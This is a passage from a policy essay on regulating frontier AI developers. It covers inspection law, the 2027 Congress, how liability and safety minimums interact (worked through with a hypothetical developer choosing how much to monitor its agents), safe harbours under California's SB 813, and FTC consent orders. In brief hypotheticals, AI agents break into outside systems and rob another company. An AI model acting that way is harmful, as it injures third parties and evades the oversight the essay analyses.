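The trade commission can demand documents without suspecting a violation, as the Supreme Court held in *Morton Salt*, but surprise inspections are harder to justify. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they were punished for refusing it. The Court recognised only a few exceptions, for closely regulated industries such as mining and gun sales. Developers could raise the same objection to ARI's examiners, Jayapal's inspectors and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who would have access "at any time". A statute could address this by letting a developer challenge a demand before a judge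 within a day or two and requiring it to preserve its logs until then.

Requiring public disclosure can also violate the right not to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A rule requiring developers to report how often their agents broke into outside systems is easier to defend, because those reports would be factual. ARI's requirement that public frameworks cover "harmful manipulation", including influence operations, comes closer to the California law. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring developers to publish facts about tests and incidents but send contested judgments to the regulator in confidence.

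### The next Congress

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin judges in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably win their support. Overriding a presidential veto is much harder, because it would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members even if every Democrat voted in favour.

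Trahan's revision could both lose and attract support. The July bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. A bill that let stronger state laws survive would also appeal less to companies that want one national rule. On the other hand, Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. He is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

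Narrower measures have better prospects. Moran has proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, and that the department tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A bill from George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would have federal scientists track how far AI systems are improving themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Moran and Whitesides also help lead a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Supporters could attach measures like these to a budget or defence bill, which a President finds harder to veto.

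Democrats have not yet agreed on who would handle a larger bill. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work.

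## How supervision and liability affect each other

A federal regulator for frontier AI could coexist with lawsuits. American drug makers must test a medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue if it harms them. Companies that handle toxic waste also face both safety rules and claims for damages. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson observed that economists had mostly treated rules and lawsuits as substitutes, and showed why a government might want both.

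### A low minimum, with lawsuits above it

Shavell had already favoured using both supervision and liability, because some companies can't pay for the harm they cause and others aren't sued. Kolstad and colleagues found another reason to use both: companies don't know how much care a court will demand. This reason applies even to a rich company whose victims always sue.

Under a negligence rule, a company that falls just short of the court's standard of care pays for the whole harm. If the standard is only slightly uncertain, a company will take more care than is worthwhile, to be sure of meeting it. If the standard is very uncertain, the company may take too little care, because it has a fair chance of escaping liability. Kolstad and colleagues mention genetic engineering as a technology with this second problem. Frontier AI probably has it too, since courts have decided few cases involving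 it.

In the notation used earlier for Shavell's work, the company minimises x + R(x)p(x)h, where R(x) is the probability that a court will demand more care than x. If a regulator requires care of at least s, the company concludes that no court will accept less, so its chance of being liable at any level of care x above s rises from R(x) to R(x)/R(s).

For example, suppose a developer called Calder can choose between no, partial and full monitoring of its AI agents. Its lawyers estimate a 60% chance that a court would accept no monitoring, a 10% chance that it would demand partial monitoring and a 30% chance that it would demand full monitoring. The table gives yearly figures.

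| Monitoring | Cost | Expected harm | Cost plus harm | Calder's expected cost, lawsuits only | Calder's expected cost if partial monitoring is the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100m | $100m | $40m | Illegal |
| Partial | $20m | $70m | $90m | $41m | $72.5m |
| Full | $45m | $30m | $75m | $45m | $45m |

Full monitoring is best for society, but Calder does nothing if lawsuits are the only threat it faces. Once the regulator requires partial monitoring, the chance that a court will demand full monitoring rises to 75% (30% divided by 40%), and the threat of a lawsuit leads Calder to choose full monitoring. This is why Kolstad and colleagues conclude that the required minimum should usually be lower than the level of care that is best for society. They would not add a minimum where companies already take too much care, because those companies would then take even more.

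Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on how a company thinks courts will treat the rule. A judge who would have accepted no monitoring might accept the new minimum instead. The chance of needing full monitoring would then stay at 30%, and Calder would stop at partial monitoring because it costs $41 million instead of $45 million. Partial monitoring is still better than none, but the rule would not have made lawsuits more effective. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, add that the original argument needs a further mild assumption.

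The model also leaves out bankruptcy. If a catastrophe would cost more than a company could ever pay, liability gives the company little reason to take more care than the regulatory minimum, so that minimum has to be close to the best level of care. A regulator might therefore set modest requirements against fraud and leave the rest to lawsuits, but set much stricter requirements against mass casualties. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, find another reason to combine liability with regulation, which is that courts can't fully compensate people for death or serious injury.

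### Evidence and secrecy

Courts would be more predictable if they knew what careful developers do. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. A supervisor would know more, because it would have seen which safeguards each developer uses and how well they work. Its warnings could also be evidence of what a developer knew, much as a steamboat inspector's written notice of a defect was after 1852. If Calder had ignored its supervisors' order and its agents had then robbed another company, the order would have been strong evidence of negligence.

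The victim might never see it, though. American banking agencies treat examination reports and supervisory letters as their own property, even copies in a bank's files, and generally forbid the bank to release them without permission. A plaintiff who wants them has to ask the agency and, if it refuses, a court. Courts recognise a privilege for examiners' opinions and recommendations, but usually not for facts, and a judge can override it if the plaintiff's need is strong enough. Since 2006, banks have also been able to show supervisors their lawyers' confidential advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

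Managers will speak more freely under this secrecy because their answers won't appear in a lawsuit, which eases Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. But if an AI law copied the banking rules completely, officials could know exactly why an accident happened while the victims lost their lawsuits for lack of evidence.

The rules for air-crash investigations offer a possible compromise. In a suit for damages, plaintiffs can use the factual reports of the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause of the crash. An AI law could similarly protect supervisors' opinions and their conversations with staff, while leaving test results and logs open to the courts. It should also require developers to preserve those logs so that they still exist when a court needs them.

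### When compliance is a defence

A developer sued for negligence could cite its compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care, but in most cases compliance would not be conclusive. In a 1987 draft of their article, Kolstad and colleagues wrote that no court accepted it as a complete defence to negligence. Congress can provide something close to a complete defence, and the Supreme Court has reached opposite results on this question for medical devices and drugs.

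In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's negligence suit against the manufacturer. A balloon catheter had burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, after a type of review that took officials an average of 1,200 hours per device. A federal law barred states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for such devices, and the Court reasoned that a negligence verdict would add one. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks the federal requirements.

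Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and it reached an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but a Vermont jury found the warning inadequate. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict because Congress had not barred such lawsuits over prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The Court added that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially after the drugs go on sale, and that lawsuits uncover hazards the agency has missed.

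That reasoning fits frontier AI better than *Riegel* does. A regulator could spend 1,200 hours on a model and the developer could change it the following week. Ordinary supervision is an even weaker basis for a defence than approval, because supervisors look closely at only some of what a company does. If Calder could defend itself by saying its supervisors hadn't objected, it would have a reason to bury its worst problems in long reports. A statute could prevent this by stating that supervisors' silence is not evidence of care.

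### The safe-harbour bargain

A safe harbour offers developers legal protection in return for meeting a standard. Under Ball's proposal, a developer could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body. If the body found that the developer met a heightened standard of care, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The protection would not cover a developer's own accidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, or claims under consumer-protection and civil-rights laws.

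Developers would gain predictability, since specialists would tell them in advance what careful development means. But Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it needs a real threat of liability to attract them. If certification cost Calder $25 million a year and it expected to pay only $10 million a year in misuse claims, it would decline. If Weil is right that standard testing would probably defeat such claims, developers may value the protection too little to accept demanding oversight.

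California's SB 813 began as a broader version of this bargain. Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, even when no customer had misused the model. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Chamber of Commerce and an association of plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill.

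Lawmakers then removed most of the protection, as the successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption of reasonable care, which the plaintiff could rebut |
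| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
| September 2026, as signed | Government Operations Agency | An audit that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Plural Policy records that the May version stalled in committee that month. By July 2026, the revived bill called for a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a stricter one for safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Chamber objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. On 24 August, lawmakers removed the commission and the state standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change.

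Governor Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September. The Government Operations Agency must decide by January 2028 how private auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. A developer may pay its auditor market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit if the auditor followed a standard "identified under this chapter". That phrase may be hard to apply, because the state no longer has to write its own standards.

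Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the meaning of the evidence clause is unclear, but that courts may treat an audit as a point in a company's favour. The clause could also help plaintiffs. It makes it relevant that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found, and a critical report that the company ignored would hurt its defence. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom brought the deadline for the auditors' criteria forward to May 2027. He also asked for advice on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers, which would be much closer to supervision than a voluntary audit.

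### Why exceed the standard?

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it removes the reason to do better than the standard. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. If partial monitoring gave Calder a complete defence in the earlier example, Calder would spend $20 million on it and do no more. Cost and harm would then total $90 million a year, compared with $75 million under full monitoring.

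Ball's answer is the heightened standard of care. If certifiers demanded full monitoring, Calder would provide it and the loss would disappear. But certifiers would then need to know the best level of care, which regulators tend not to know. They would also have to keep raising the standard as better methods appeared, because a protected developer would have less reason to look for them. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presents the original bill as a way to reward cooperation and early action instead of leaving accountability to litigation. A rebuttable presumption would have kept some of that reward, while letting a victim win by proving that a certified developer had ignored an obvious danger. The signed law gives developers less protection and therefore less reason to volunteer for an audit.

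### When enforcement creates supervision

An enforcement case can also end in years of oversight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often settles through a consent order, in which a company agrees to change its practices and submit to outside assessments, typically for 20 years. Because the FTC can seek penalties if the company breaks the order, it gains continuing authority over that company without any new law.

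Facebook accepted such an order, which became final in 2012, after the commission accused it of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. The company had to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to review it every two years. PwC, the accounting firm that did the reviews, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The public learned the scale in 2018, when Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

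In 2019 the commission accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order and imposed a new one with a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of the company's revenue in 2018. Facebook's shares had risen when news of the fine leaked, so investors had probably feared worse. The new order came much closer to supervision:

- Assessors must gather their own evidence and may not rely mainly on what managers tell them. The commission can reject or remove an assessor.
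- Facebook must review the privacy risks of new products before launch and report incidents affecting at least 500 users within 30 days.
- Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance every quarter, and an independent committee of the board oversees privacy.

The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, argued that it left Facebook's business incentives intact and gave executives too much immunity. The settlement released Facebook and its executives from the commission's claims that they had violated the 2012 order before June 2019. The commission therefore gave up some enforcement for past conduct to get closer oversight of future conduct.

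In 2023 the commission said that the new assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme, and it proposed stricter terms. The company, by then called Meta, disputed the accusations and challenged the commission in court. The stronger powers probably helped, since the new assessor found gaps while the earlier one had missed a scandal. But nobody can say how Facebook would have treated users' data without either order, and the gaps remained for some time after the assessor found them.

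The FTC's current inquiry could lead to a similar order against OpenAI or Anthropic. Reviews every two years would be far too slow, since OpenAI's warning signs and the attack on Hugging Face all occurred within eight weeks. An order could instead require monthly incident reports and an assessor's review before the company restarted a test that had gone wrong. The order would still come only after a suspected violation and bind only the developer the commission had investigated.
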